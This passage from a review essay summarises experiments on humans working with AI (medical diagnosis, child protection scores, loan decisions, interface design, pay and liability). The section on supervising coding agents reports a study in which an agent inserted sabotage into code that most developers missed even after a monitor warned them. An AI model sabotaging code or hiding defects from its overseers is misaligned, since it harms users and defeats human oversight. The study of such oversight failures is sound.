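In one study of medical diagnosis, physicians failed to benefit from an AI that was better at the task than they were. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment from November and December 2023 in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, a final diagnosis and sensible next steps. The cases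 had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training.

The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference of 2 percentage points (interval −4 to 8) could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

That gap doesn't prove that physicians rejected good advice. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the physicians wrote their own. Of the 50 physicians, 14 had used ChatGPT at most once before. Sánchez points out that the trial tested none of the proposed explanations, which include poor prompts, attachment to a first impression and dismissal of correct suggestions.

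A later trial removed much of the difficulty of writing prompts. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same cases and scoring with 70 clinicians between December 2024 and January 2025. Clinicians pasted the whole case into a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had set up to give its own assessment, compare it with the clinician's and comment on the differences. One group consulted it from the start, and the other answered first, then revised their answers after consulting it.

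| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians before seeing the AI's opinion | 75% |
| Clinicians who answered first, then saw the AI's opinion | 82% |
| Clinicians who used the AI from the start | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% (90% in the paper's abstract) |

This time AI clearly helped, which suggests that much of the problem in the earlier trial was how physicians used GPT-4. The comparison is only suggestive, because the customised version also offered more diagnoses and next steps than the physicians were required to give. There was still no synergy, since the clinicians' scores were not significantly different from the AI's, though the AI's score is based on only 30 answers.

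Among clinicians who answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the case a second time. To beat the AI, the clinicians would have needed to improve its answers more often than they made them worse, and these figures don't show whether they did.

The order of work may also have affected the AI. The researchers had told GPT-4 to assess each case independently before considering the clinician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced it anyway. That would make it less likely to correct a clinician's mistakes. Clinicians who used the AI from the start scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first.

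People with less expertise can gain far more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students were randomly assigned to work with or without a language model. Those with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. In one case, about a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model got the diagnosis right and none of the others did. This is strong evidence that the model helped the students, but it doesn't show whether the students added anything to the model's own answers.

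None of these trials shows that AI alone would outperform doctors in a clinic. Goh and colleagues note that clinicians had already examined the patients, then selected and summarised the relevant facts. A physician on a ward has to collect those facts, and may learn things from the patient that the AI is never given.

### Child protection: a score that left out the current report

In *Better Together?* (2025, revised February 2026), Grimon and Mills tested an algorithm in a field experiment at a Colorado county's child protection agency, where workers did have such information. Teams of about five social workers discuss each report of abuse or neglect, usually on the next weekday morning, and decide whether to investigate. They send an investigator in about 30% of cases.

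The algorithm gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of being placed in foster care within two years. It was a fairly simple statistical model that relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection services and did not use the current allegation. Workers could already look up nearly everything it used, so the score mainly saved them from piecing together a long history.

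From November 2020 to March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned households to have their scores shown to the team or hidden. The trial covered 4,681 children. Workers were free to ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

Grimon and Mills measured harm using hospital records from across the state, so that they didn't have to rely on the agency's own judgements. They combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, including injuries and exposure to drugs, into one index. Harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower among children whose scores the workers could see (*p* = 0.046). Hospital admissions involving injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, though this result is less certain (*p* = 0.068). The share of children with extremely high harm fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%.

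The agency achieved this because its workers chose better among children with similar scores. It did not investigate more families, or more of the children with high scores. When workers had access to the algorithm, the children they decided not to investigate suffered less harm afterwards, and investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%.

A possible explanation comes from the teams' notes. When workers could see the score, they more often mentioned siblings, custody and whether a problem was new or long-standing. Grimon and Mills think the score summarised the family's history, so workers could concentrate on what the current report added to it. The reduction in harm came almost entirely from cases where the notes expressed uncertainty. This account also explains why the social workers, who knew that the algorithm had not seen the allegation, did better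 than the radiologists, who saw the same image as their AI and had difficulty allowing for the overlap.

The evidence of benefit is promising but not yet firm. All six components of the index fell, but no single reduction was significant at the 5% level. The researchers had specified the components in advance, but not how to combine them, and a simpler count of visits gave a weaker result (*p* = 0.10). Reports to the agency about the same children did not fall significantly.

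The experiment also can't establish synergy, because the algorithm alone didn't decide any group of cases. State law ruled that out. For example, the agency must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history and the child's score is low. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They made assumptions that favoured the algorithm, such as that the children it passed over would have been no worse off without an investigation. Workers with the algorithm still did at least about as well as the algorithm alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The estimate also suggests that the algorithm alone would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without it.

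### The cases side by side

In every row of the table where the AI was better alone and people could overrule it or choose what to delegate, the team scored no higher than the AI. The teams that beat a stronger AI used a rule to decide who settled each case. The tasks differ too much for this pattern alone to show that the rules caused the better results. But the experiments on photographs and fact-checking each compared a rule with letting people decide, using the same task and the same AI, and the rule did better in both experiments.

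| Case | Better alone | Who chose the split | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | AI, by the specialists' standard | Radiologist | No average gain in accuracy |
| Consultants' product launch | AI alone not tested | Consultant | Better than people alone |
| Consultants' business case | People | Consultant | 19 points worse than people alone |
| Programming, early 2025 | AI alone not tested | Programmer | 19% slower than without AI |
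| Judging applicants' maths, 85% AI | AI | Recruiter | 74%, below the AI's 85% |
| Job interviews | AI alone not tested | Firm, in advance | 12% more job offers |
| Classifying photographs | AI | Person | 74%, below the AI's 77% |
| Classifying photographs | AI | Rule based on the AI's confidence | 87%, above both (calculated) |
| Swedish breast screening | AI alone not tested | Rule based on the AI's risk score | 29% more cancers found, 44% fewer readings |
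| Fact-checking | AI | Person | 72%, below the AI's 73% |
| Fact-checking | AI | Rule based on the AI's confidence | 75%, above both |
| Classifying birds | People | Person | 90%, above both |
| Diagnosis, 2023 | AI | Physician | 76%, below the AI's 92% |
| Diagnosis, 2024–25 | AI | Clinician | 82–85%, no better than the AI |
| Child protection | AI alone not tested | Team of social workers | Less harm than without AI |

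## Interfaces that change when people rely on AI

When a person has to make the final decision, an organisation can't assign each case to the person or the AI, whichever would handle it better, but it can change what the person sees of the AI's work and when. A good design makes people follow the AI more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. Many designs only make people follow it more, or less, whether it is right or wrong.

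In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), some participants saw only the AI's overall recommendation, while others also saw what it concluded from each type of input, with explanations. The AI was right in 75% of cases. The last row below shows the calculated result if participants behaved the same way with an AI that was right in only 40%.

| | Recommendation only | With detail and explanations |
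|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Followed right advice or rejected wrong advice | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| The same, if the AI were right in 40% of cases | 53.4% | 52.2% |

The extra detail made people follow the AI more often, but they became no better at telling right advice from wrong. The rise in following wrong advice could be due to chance. They gained because this AI was usually right. With the poor AI in the last row, the same change in behaviour would do slight harm.

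### Showing the AI's confidence

People don't always act on an AI's confidence score, which is meant to help them rely on the AI when its confidence is high and on themselves when it is low. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites an experiment in which showing the AI's confidence brought people's trust closer to what the AI deserved but was not enough to improve joint decisions. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, the AI's stated confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer.

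Confidence scores can affect how sure people feel. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Whether the AI was right made even less difference to their confidence.

An overconfident AI need not mislead people who know how to interpret its confidence scores. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes an online experiment in which participants judged whether an AI's answers were right, and the AI was right half the time. With ordinary scores, the best policy was to accept any answer with a confidence above 50%. Inflating the scores in another condition raised the best cut-off to 75%. The gap between the scores for right and wrong answers stayed the same, so a person who used the new cut-off would judge the answers just as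 well as before, but one who kept to 50% would accept about half of the wrong answers. Finding the right cut-off takes feedback, which many users, such as recruiters, seldom get.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* cites a study in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI appeared more confident than it was. This makes sense if they had been giving good advice too little weight, but overstating the AI's confidence doesn't help them spot bad advice. The paper's own method, which adjusts calibrated probabilities for the way people misperceive them, also improved decisions.

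Language models often convey confidence through fluent prose instead of a number. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations also take more time to read.

### Explanations

Explanations are meant to help people catch an AI's mistakes, since a person who sees that the AI's reason doesn't fit the case can reject its answer. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence...*, pooled 11 comparisons of people's accuracy when they received AI predictions with and without explanations. Explanations raised accuracy by 0.07 standard deviations, but the interval ran from −0.15 to 0.30, so there was no clear benefit. People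 who received explained predictions were 0.59 standard deviations more accurate than people with no AI, but the first result suggests that most of this gain came from the predictions themselves.

Effects vary widely around the average. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect in another experiment could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. They also counted some plain confidence scores as explanations, and their search ended in February 2022, before today's chatbots.

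Explanations seem to help more when people can check them. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. In their experiments, easy-to-understand explanations reduced over-reliance.

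An explanation can also teach people about themselves. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports an experiment with 149 German estate agents, who predicted the asking prices of four flats. They could delegate any of these predictions to an AI without seeing what it predicted. Beforehand, half of them saw charts of how features such as floor area and year of construction affected the AI's predictions in general.

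| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prices agents expected to get right | 54% | 44% |
| Share they got right (within 10%) | 11% | 14% |
| Flats delegated | 41% | 54% |
| Average error, agents and AI together | €335,000 | €184,000 |

The agents who saw the charts were still far too confident, but less so. Their own predictions did not clearly improve, but they chose better which flats to delegate. If the first group had simply delegated 54% of the flats, with no change in the average error on those they kept or delegated, the joint error would have fallen only to about €290,000. When agents had to decide whether to delegate before seeing a flat's details, the charts did not help, which suggests that the agents had not just learned to price flats.

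In a second experiment, 200 finance and insurance workers recruited on Prolific predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. The explanation reduced their overconfidence from 11.8 to 4.2 percentage points and raised joint accuracy from 63.2% to 66.0%. The effects arose mainly when people saw that the AI's reasoning differed from their own, which made them doubt themselves.

People saw these explanations before starting the work, and the explanations covered the AI's general method, so they could not make a particular wrong answer more persuasive. They also added no time to each case. But an explanation based on a spurious pattern could make people doubt sound judgement. The estate agents also still did worse than the AI alone, whose average error was €114,000.

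### Answering first

Some designs make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This gives them their own judgement to compare with the AI's, but may also make them reluctant to change it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% right alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, although they had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time. Accuracy was 48.8% after they also saw explanations, while confidence rose over the three stages. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer from the start, so it can't show whether answering first caused participants to score below 76%.

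Two experiments with professionals give little reason to expect a benefit from having people answer before they see the AI's output. Dreyfuss and Hoong varied whether loan specialists estimated the chance of repayment before seeing the AI's assessment, and found no systematic effect on the specialists' decisions. In the diagnosis trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who answered first did worse on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who had the AI from the start.

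Other designs force people to think, for example by delaying the AI's answer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which features of this kind reduced over-reliance. But a design that made people resist all advice would also reduce over-reliance, so tests should also check whether people still accept good advice. Raees and Papangelis found mixed results for such interventions in their review, and some designs made appropriate reliance worse or left it unchanged.

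People who answer first also have to do every case unaided, which gives up the time the AI might have saved. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) adds that people who write with AI want to work without interruption, which makes repeated stops harder to accept. The safety net in German breast screening avoided most of this burden by interrupting radiologists only when they had dismissed a scan that the AI rated highly suspicious.

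### Teaching people where the AI fails

If people know which cases the AI gets wrong, they can ignore it on those and follow it on the rest. *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Kawakami and colleagues in which feedback and information about the AI helped decision-makers identify its mistakes. That kind of help is more specific than the brief prompting lesson that failed to help the BCG consultants. Dreyfuss and Hoong are more doubtful about training in general. They cite research in which attempts to correct people's reasoning mostly failed unless the training was extensive, and any benefit was limited to the subject taught. Examples of the AI's failures also go out of date when the model changes.

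Spitzer and colleagues tested a simpler approach, giving people statistics to consult while deciding. They asked 240 people on Prolific whether various Americans earned more than $50,000 a year, based on age, education, occupation and working hours. For each of 12 cases, participants chose whether to delegate the decision to an AI before seeing its answer. One group could look up how income varied with each attribute in the data. Another could look up how accurate the AI was for different values of each attribute, and a third had both kinds of information.

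| Information available | Gain in joint accuracy over no information (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Income patterns in the data | 1.7 |
| The AI's accuracy by attribute | 2.5 |
| Both | 7.2 |

Only the last gain was statistically significant (*p* = 0.003). The researchers suggest that people need the income patterns to judge their own chances and the accuracy figures to judge the AI's.

More delegation can't explain the whole gain. The group with both kinds of information delegated only about 0.7 more cases out of 12 than the control group, so even if every extra delegation had corrected a wrong answer, accuracy would have risen by less than 6 points. The income patterns also showed people how to do the task, so part of the gain may come from better answers on the cases they didn't delegate. Participants with both kinds of information reported a higher mental load.

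People could not learn from the statistics what information the AI lacked. Someone with contextual information also needs to know that the AI lacks it, as the social workers in Colorado knew. Otherwise, they may assume that the AI has already taken it into account. No experiment described here isolates the effect of telling people what an AI lacks.

### A plain yes or no

Showing people less can also improve their decisions. Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this in late 2024 with 149 American loan specialists, who had an average of 12 years' experience. Each specialist decided whether to approve real past loan applications under five conditions. The AI had all the information the specialists had. By itself, it would have been right 82% of the time, compared with 66% for approving every loan.

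| What the specialist saw of the AI's assessment | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The exact probability of repayment | 70% |
| Whether the probability was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether the probability was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether the probability was above 70% | 67% |

Wrongly approving and wrongly refusing a loan cost the same in this experiment, so the specialist should approve any loan with more than a 50% chance of repayment. With a cut-off of 70%, the message for a loan with a 60% chance is "no", which is wrong.

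To see why the plain message helped, suppose that half of all loans are repaid, and the AI gives one loan a 55% chance of repayment and another 95%. A specialist reads both applications, estimates a 35% chance for each, and combines that with the AI's estimate as if the two were independent. If the message is only "above 50%", the specialist knows that such loans have an average repayment chance of 75%.

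| | Loan rated 55% | Loan rated 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist sees the exact probability | 40%, refuse | 91%, approve |
| Specialist sees "above 50%" | 62%, approve | 62%, approve |
| Best decision if the specialist knows nothing extra | Approve | Approve |
| Best decision if the 35% rests on separate evidence | Refuse | Approve |

If the AI has already used everything in the application, the specialist's 35% adds nothing and the best decision is to approve both loans. The plain message leads to that decision because it groups the weak "yes" with the strong one. It hides the difference between 55% and 95%, but the specialist doesn't need it because both loans should be approved. Without extra knowledge, the specialist also can't tell when the AI is wrong, so the design should get them to follow the AI more often in all cases.

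Now suppose the 35% is based on contextual information, such as a phone call in which the applicant mentioned losing a job. The specialist should then refuse the first loan and approve the second, but can do so only by seeing the exact probabilities. This is one reason the plain message may not work elsewhere. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, where people could find evidence that the AI lacked, a three-level signal did no better than exact probabilities.

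Specialists also worked faster with the plain message, taking about 43 seconds per application, 7% less than with the exact probability. But when they could choose, 69 preferred the exact probability, 45 a yes-or-no message and 35 no AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong predict that choosing a cut-off for each specialist would add another 2.5 percentage points, and they have registered a second experiment, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, to test this.

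### Advice that allows for what the person knows

When the person does have contextual information, the most accurate prediction may not be the best advice. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) showed this with 1,083 people on Prolific, who decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants. Participants saw only the role each applicant wanted, and the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Someone who made the best use of either the role or the personality type alone would have been right 76% of the time.

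At least half of the applicants with personality type E were good, but only because the group included engineers, who were all good. An algorithm that must decide alone should therefore hire everyone of type E. But participants already knew that every engineer was good and needed help only with the other applicants, so a "complementary" algorithm considered only the non-engineers and recommended against hiring type E. That advice is wrong for engineers, but it does no harm if participants overrule it in those cases.

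| Advice | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| The algorithm's best stand-alone prediction | 76.2% |
| Stand-alone prediction, but silent on some types | 78.8% |
| Complementary advice | 81.6% |
| Complementary advice, but silent on some types | 80.1% |

The bottom three designs all achieved synergy. With the stand-alone prediction, giving no advice in some cases helped because participants could rely on the role where it was more informative. Participants went against the complementary advice in 25.6% of cases, compared with 19.7% for the stand-alone prediction, and going against the complementary advice improved the results on balance. Choosing an algorithm by how often people followed its advice would have favored the worse one.

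A perfectly rational person would have done best with the complementary advice that gave no recommendation for some types, making just one mistake in 25, but real participants made about five. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that the complexity of advice can itself cause mistakes.

This setting favours complementary advice. Participants could see at any time how role and personality determined who was good, and the screen reminded them that the algorithm didn't have information about the role. About 35% of those who started the survey failed a comprehension test and could not take part. In a real firm, the designer rarely knows exactly what a manager knows. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest starting from records of unaided decisions and training the algorithm on where people go wrong. This assumes that people accept advice more readily in the cases they would otherwise misjudge.

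### Supervising several agents

Someone who supervises several AI agents has to judge whether the finished work is right and also notice which agent needs attention. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for developers who run coding agents side by side. The tool helps them work out which tasks depend on each other, logs what each agent does and shows on a dashboard which agents are waiting for an answer.

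Sixteen developers did short coding tasks with and without the tool. With it, they completed work items at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at their busiest moment. They said keeping track took less effort, and 14 of them preferred the tool to their usual set-up. But they did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting agents that had gone wrong. The tool made it easier to keep up with agents, but that doesn't mean it helped developers know when to reject the agents' work.

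*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that gives an overview of what a system of agents has done and lets users open the details. Users found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate at judging whether the work was correct. The interface saves time, but the added confidence could make people stop checking too soon.

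In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. The number of defects they caught varied widely between tasks, while their confidence hardly varied. More logs or more tests of the same kind would not have helped them. *Looks Fine to Me* argues that people need help recognising when the evidence in front of them can't support their conclusion. An interface might provide this help by marking the requirements that no test has covered.

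Warnings don't always make people look more closely. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that an agent had inserted into their code. When a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% still accepted the malicious code, and some said they had not dwelt on the alert. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cautions that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, so these rates may not match those in ordinary work, where developers know the code better but have less time to check it.

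## Pay, effort and accountability

A worker who has a good interface and correctly judges their own competence and the AI's can still divide the work badly from their employer's point of view. The worker has to make the effort of doing or checking a task, but most of the harm from a mistake falls on the employer.

Suppose that delegating a task to an AI loses the firm 3 in expected value, because the AI makes more mistakes, but saves the worker 5 in effort. The firm wants the worker to do the task. In Gans's model, the worker cares about the firm's loss as much as the firm does, but also counts their own effort. They therefore delegate whenever

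*U* ≥ −*c*,

where *U* is the value of delegation to the firm and *c* is the effort it saves. The firm wants delegation only when *U* is at least 0. Here *U* is −3 and *c* is 5, so the worker delegates. Even a worker who gave their own effort less weight than the firm's loss would delegate, as long as that weight was above 3/5.

Such over-delegation hurts the firm but is not always wasteful. If the firm had to pay the worker at least 5 extra to do the task by hand, it would do better to accept the loss of 3. If the loss were 8, the firm could pay the worker 6 extra to do the task by hand, and both would gain.

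Managers may not notice the problem. On Gans's bridge, using the AI for every task was worth −0.13 per task, so a worker who saved more than 0.13 in effort per task would still do it. A manager who relied on the engineer's 5-metre average would estimate the value at +0.17 and see no reason to object.

### Doing, delegating or checking

In Huang and colleagues' model, a worker can do a task, delegate it, or delegate it and check the result. The worker picks the option with the best balance of reward and effort.

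Take the unusual cases from the 100-case example, where the AI gets 60% right and the person 80%. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 to the worker, doing a case costs 1.8 in effort, and checking costs 0.5. Doing a case is then worth 6.2, and delegating it unchecked is worth 6. If the worker catches a share φ of the AI's mistakes and redoes those cases, delegating and checking is worth

10(0.6 + 0.32φ) − 0.5 − 0.4φ × 1.8 = 5.5 + 2.48φ.

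| Share of AI mistakes the worker would catch | Value of delegating and checking | Worker's best choice | Right answers per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.12 | Do every case | 80 |
| 30% | 6.24 | Delegate and check | 69.6 |
| 90% | 7.73 | Delegate and check | 88.8 |

The worker who is slightly better at checking gets about ten fewer answers right. Checking skill makes no difference until the worker starts to delegate. The AI's answers then replace the worker's own in every case. Near the switching point, delegating is worth almost the same to the worker as answering alone, because the saved effort makes up for the lower chance of success, but the firm gets the lower chance of success without benefiting from the saved effort.

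A better AI can have the same effect. If the AI's accuracy rises from 60% to 65%, the worker who catches 25% of its mistakes also starts delegating, and their score falls from 80 to 72. Dell'Acqua's theory of recruiters' falling attention predicts something similar.

Doubling the reward for a right answer would lead both of these workers to do the cases themselves, but it would not remove the jump. Workers would now switch once they caught about 48% of the AI's mistakes, and their scores would fall from 80 to about 75. Huang and colleagues also consider rewarding workers for checking, which is possible only if the firm can observe it. In their model, more workers then check, and the range of workers whose results get worse with AI shrinks.

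The example fixes how much effort a check takes, but workers in the full model choose how hard to look. The jump also becomes gradual if delegating becomes steadily more burdensome for the worker as they delegate more. To show how a firm might apply the model, the researchers fitted it to one radiologist from the chest X-ray data. With AI, this radiologist took about a third less time and matched the expert labels on all 14 findings in 15 of 38 cases, compared with 17 without AI. The model implies that the radiologist caught about 9% of the AI's mistakes, but a difference of two cases is far too small to test the model.

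### What pay can correct

Paying workers more for right answers helps when they know which option is better but find it too much effort. If they are wrong about which option is better, higher pay can make matters worse.

The person in the 100-case example knows how accurate the AI is but thinks their own accuracy is 97% when it is really 80%. A mistake loses as much as a right answer gains, and the effort of handling a case cancels a tenth of that gain. Under Bansal and colleagues' rule, this person accepts the AI's answer if its accuracy is at least 0.97 − 0.1/2, or 92%. They let the AI take the routine cases and get the best total, 90.5. Because they think they are more accurate than the AI, they delegate only to save effort. If the firm triples both the reward and the penalty, effort matters a third as much by comparison, and the threshold rises to 95.3%, just above the AI's 95% on routine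 cases. The person then keeps every case, and the total drops to 80.

Few experiments separate these two problems. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 97 papers on people making decisions with AI and found that 36 stated a purpose for their incentives, mostly to make the experiment more realistic. Only some varied the pay to measure its effect. The radiologists' accuracy bonus made no significant difference, which fits the view that their errors came from how they combined evidence.

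A firm could instead pay people to overrule the AI, but this changes which answer pays most as well as how hard people think. Suppose a right answer to a yes-or-no question pays 1 and every override earns an extra 0.2. Someone who thinks the AI is right with probability *P* expects to earn *P* by accepting its answer and 1 − *P* + 0.2 by overruling it. They overrule it whenever *P* is below 60%, even if they think it is probably right. If each override instead carries a penalty of 0.2, they accept the AI's answer whenever *P* is above 40%, even if they think it is probably wrong.

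*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) nevertheless argues for rewarding independent judgement selectively. It attributes much over-reliance to systems that give people no reason to put effort into checking the AI's answers, so they accept them by default. A fixed bonus may be too crude, since people should overrule the AI only in some cases. A bonus that varies with the AI's confidence could target those cases, but it requires reliable real-time estimates of that confidence, and people have to understand how the bonus works.

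### When evaluators can see reliance on AI

Workers may also care about how their use of AI looks. Almog (2025) tested this in *Barriers to AI Adoption* by hiring 450 American freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork in July 2025. The freelancers sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories. After each answer, they saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time.

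The job paid $10, and a human resources (HR) specialist's scores would help decide who was invited back at double the pay. For a randomly chosen third of the workers, the specialist saw only their final accuracy. For the others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be at the same AI-assisted task.

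| | AI use hidden | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which workers switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Both differences are significant at the 1% level. Workers whose AI use was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. These workers were also no better at choosing when to switch. Almog calculated that randomly cancelling 14% of the other group's switches would have reduced that group's gains from AI by about as much as visibility did.

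In this task, the AI was more accurate than every worker, so relying on it less was harmful. Visibility reduces reliance, while the chance to save effort increases it, so visibility might help where workers delegate too much to a weak AI. But if those workers cut back as indiscriminately as the workers in this task did, they would also reject some of the AI's good answers.

Almog's model describes the choice with a cut-off. If the AI is right with probability κ, a worker who cares only about accuracy switches whenever their confidence in their own answer is at most κ. If they expect the evaluator to penalise reliance, the cut-off falls to

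κ − λ,

where λ is the expected penalty per switch, measured in right answers. To see how large such a penalty might be, Almog asked rehired workers to score other workers' records. They took off 0.36 points for each percentage point of AI use and added about one for each point of accuracy. With λ at 0.36 and κ at 0.85, a worker would keep any answer they were more than 49% sure of.

These evaluators earned more if the people they rated highly did well in the next session, so they had a reason to ignore AI use unless it predicted lower accuracy. Some workers were reassured that the specialist already knew about their strong record on Upwork, but they used the AI no more than others whose use was visible. In a questionnaire, many said the reassurance raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

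People may rely less on AI when they expect someone to review how they used it, even if the review cannot affect their pay. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), Almog gave a similar task to 220 people on Prolific and offered a bonus that depended only on accuracy and chance. All participants were told to join a short video call afterwards to learn whether they had won it, and nearly all did. Some also expected the caller to review their AI use. They relied on AI 4.5 percentage points less than the other participants and were 2.7 points less accurate.

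A larger accuracy bonus might outweigh this discomfort, but the experiment did not vary the bonus. Changing what evaluators see or reward addresses the cause more directly. Almog suggests that managers at the child protection agency in Colorado may have reduced the stigma by encouraging social workers to consult the algorithm.

### Managers who can overrule an algorithm

Firms let managers overrule algorithms because managers may have contextual information. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) found that merchants' overrides at a car-parts retailer made decisions significantly less profitable on average. But merchants did better than the algorithm on products in their growth stage and worse on mature and declining ones. A single policy on overrides would therefore suit only some products.

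The interests managers serve can also affect how they override a model. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* compares managers' changes to a model's recommendations about which products to stock. Managers chose to stock less in 7% of their overrides for company-owned stores and 37% of those for independent stores, in line with the independent owners' preferences. For the independent stores, they often turned down products that would probably have sold. Independent owners presumably lose money on unsold stock, so a more accurate forecast would not remove their reason for caution. But the two kinds of store may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence about rewards than an experiment that randomly varied managers' pay.

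The clothing company Zara found in a pilot that managers who followed an algorithm's advice on clearance prices raised revenue by almost 6%, according to IESE Insight. If those managers chose to follow it, they may also have been better at running a sale. Firms can restrict overrides without banning them. *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*, by Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, describes two field experiments at the online retailer Zalando, where managers can override the prices that algorithms set. The first experiment blocked managers' changes on products where a profit forecast predicted those changes would do badly.

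### Liability for harm

Courts and legislators can also decide who pays for a mistake. Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, analysed the consequences in a purely theoretical model. Their AI handles a share π of situations by itself, and the user must step in for the rest, like the driver of a partly self-driving car. The user pays a share α of any harm and the manufacturer pays the remainder. A user who understands their own limits chooses the level of attention *m*, from 0 to 1, that minimises

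(1 − π) · α · *H*(*m*) + *c*(*m*),

where *H* is the expected harm when the user steps in and *c* is the cost of paying attention. For illustration, let *H* = 50(1 − *m*)² and *c* = 10*m*². The best level of attention is then as follows.

| | AI handles 40% of situations | AI handles 80% of situations |
|---|---|---|
| User pays for all harm | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| User pays for half | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Greater liability makes users more attentive, and a more autonomous AI makes them less so because they expect to step in less often. But liability can't motivate users who don't know that their attention lapses, because they expect to cause no harm and so see nothing to gain from trying harder.

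Making the manufacturer liable can lead it to build a better AI. In Obidzinski and Oytana's worked example, stepping in takes the user effort valued at 40. Stepping in also causes expected harm of 10 without AI, 20 with a low-autonomy AI and 30 with a high-autonomy one, because users are less attentive when the AI does more. The low-autonomy AI costs 5 per user to develop and the high-autonomy one costs 25. A quarter of users don't foresee the harm and will pay only for the effort they save. The profits below are for a price low enough that everyone buys.

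| AI's autonomy | How often the user steps in | Total cost to society | Manufacturer's profit if users pay for harm | Manufacturer's profit if it pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 60% | 41 | 11 | −1 |
| High | 20% | 39 | 7 | 1 |

When users pay for the harm, the manufacturer earns more from the low-autonomy AI, although the high-autonomy AI is better for society. When the manufacturer pays, it prefers the high-autonomy AI. But it can then raise its profit from 1 to 2 by charging more and selling only to users who foresee the harm, which leaves the others without an AI that would have made them safer. If all users understood their limits and could choose how attentive to be, the best rule in the model would be to make users pay for all the harm. The manufacturer would still have a reason to reduce harm, because users would pay more for a safer product.

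All of this assumes that the AI does better than the user, and the predictions have not been tested against data. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) extends the analysis to AI that only makes predictions, where the danger is that users trust it too much.

### Accuracy against enjoyment

So far, effort has counted against giving a task to a person, but people enjoy some of their work. In Bansal and colleagues' rule, effort on a task that someone would rather do than not counts in favor of giving it to them, so the AI should take over the task only if it is more accurate than the person by some margin.

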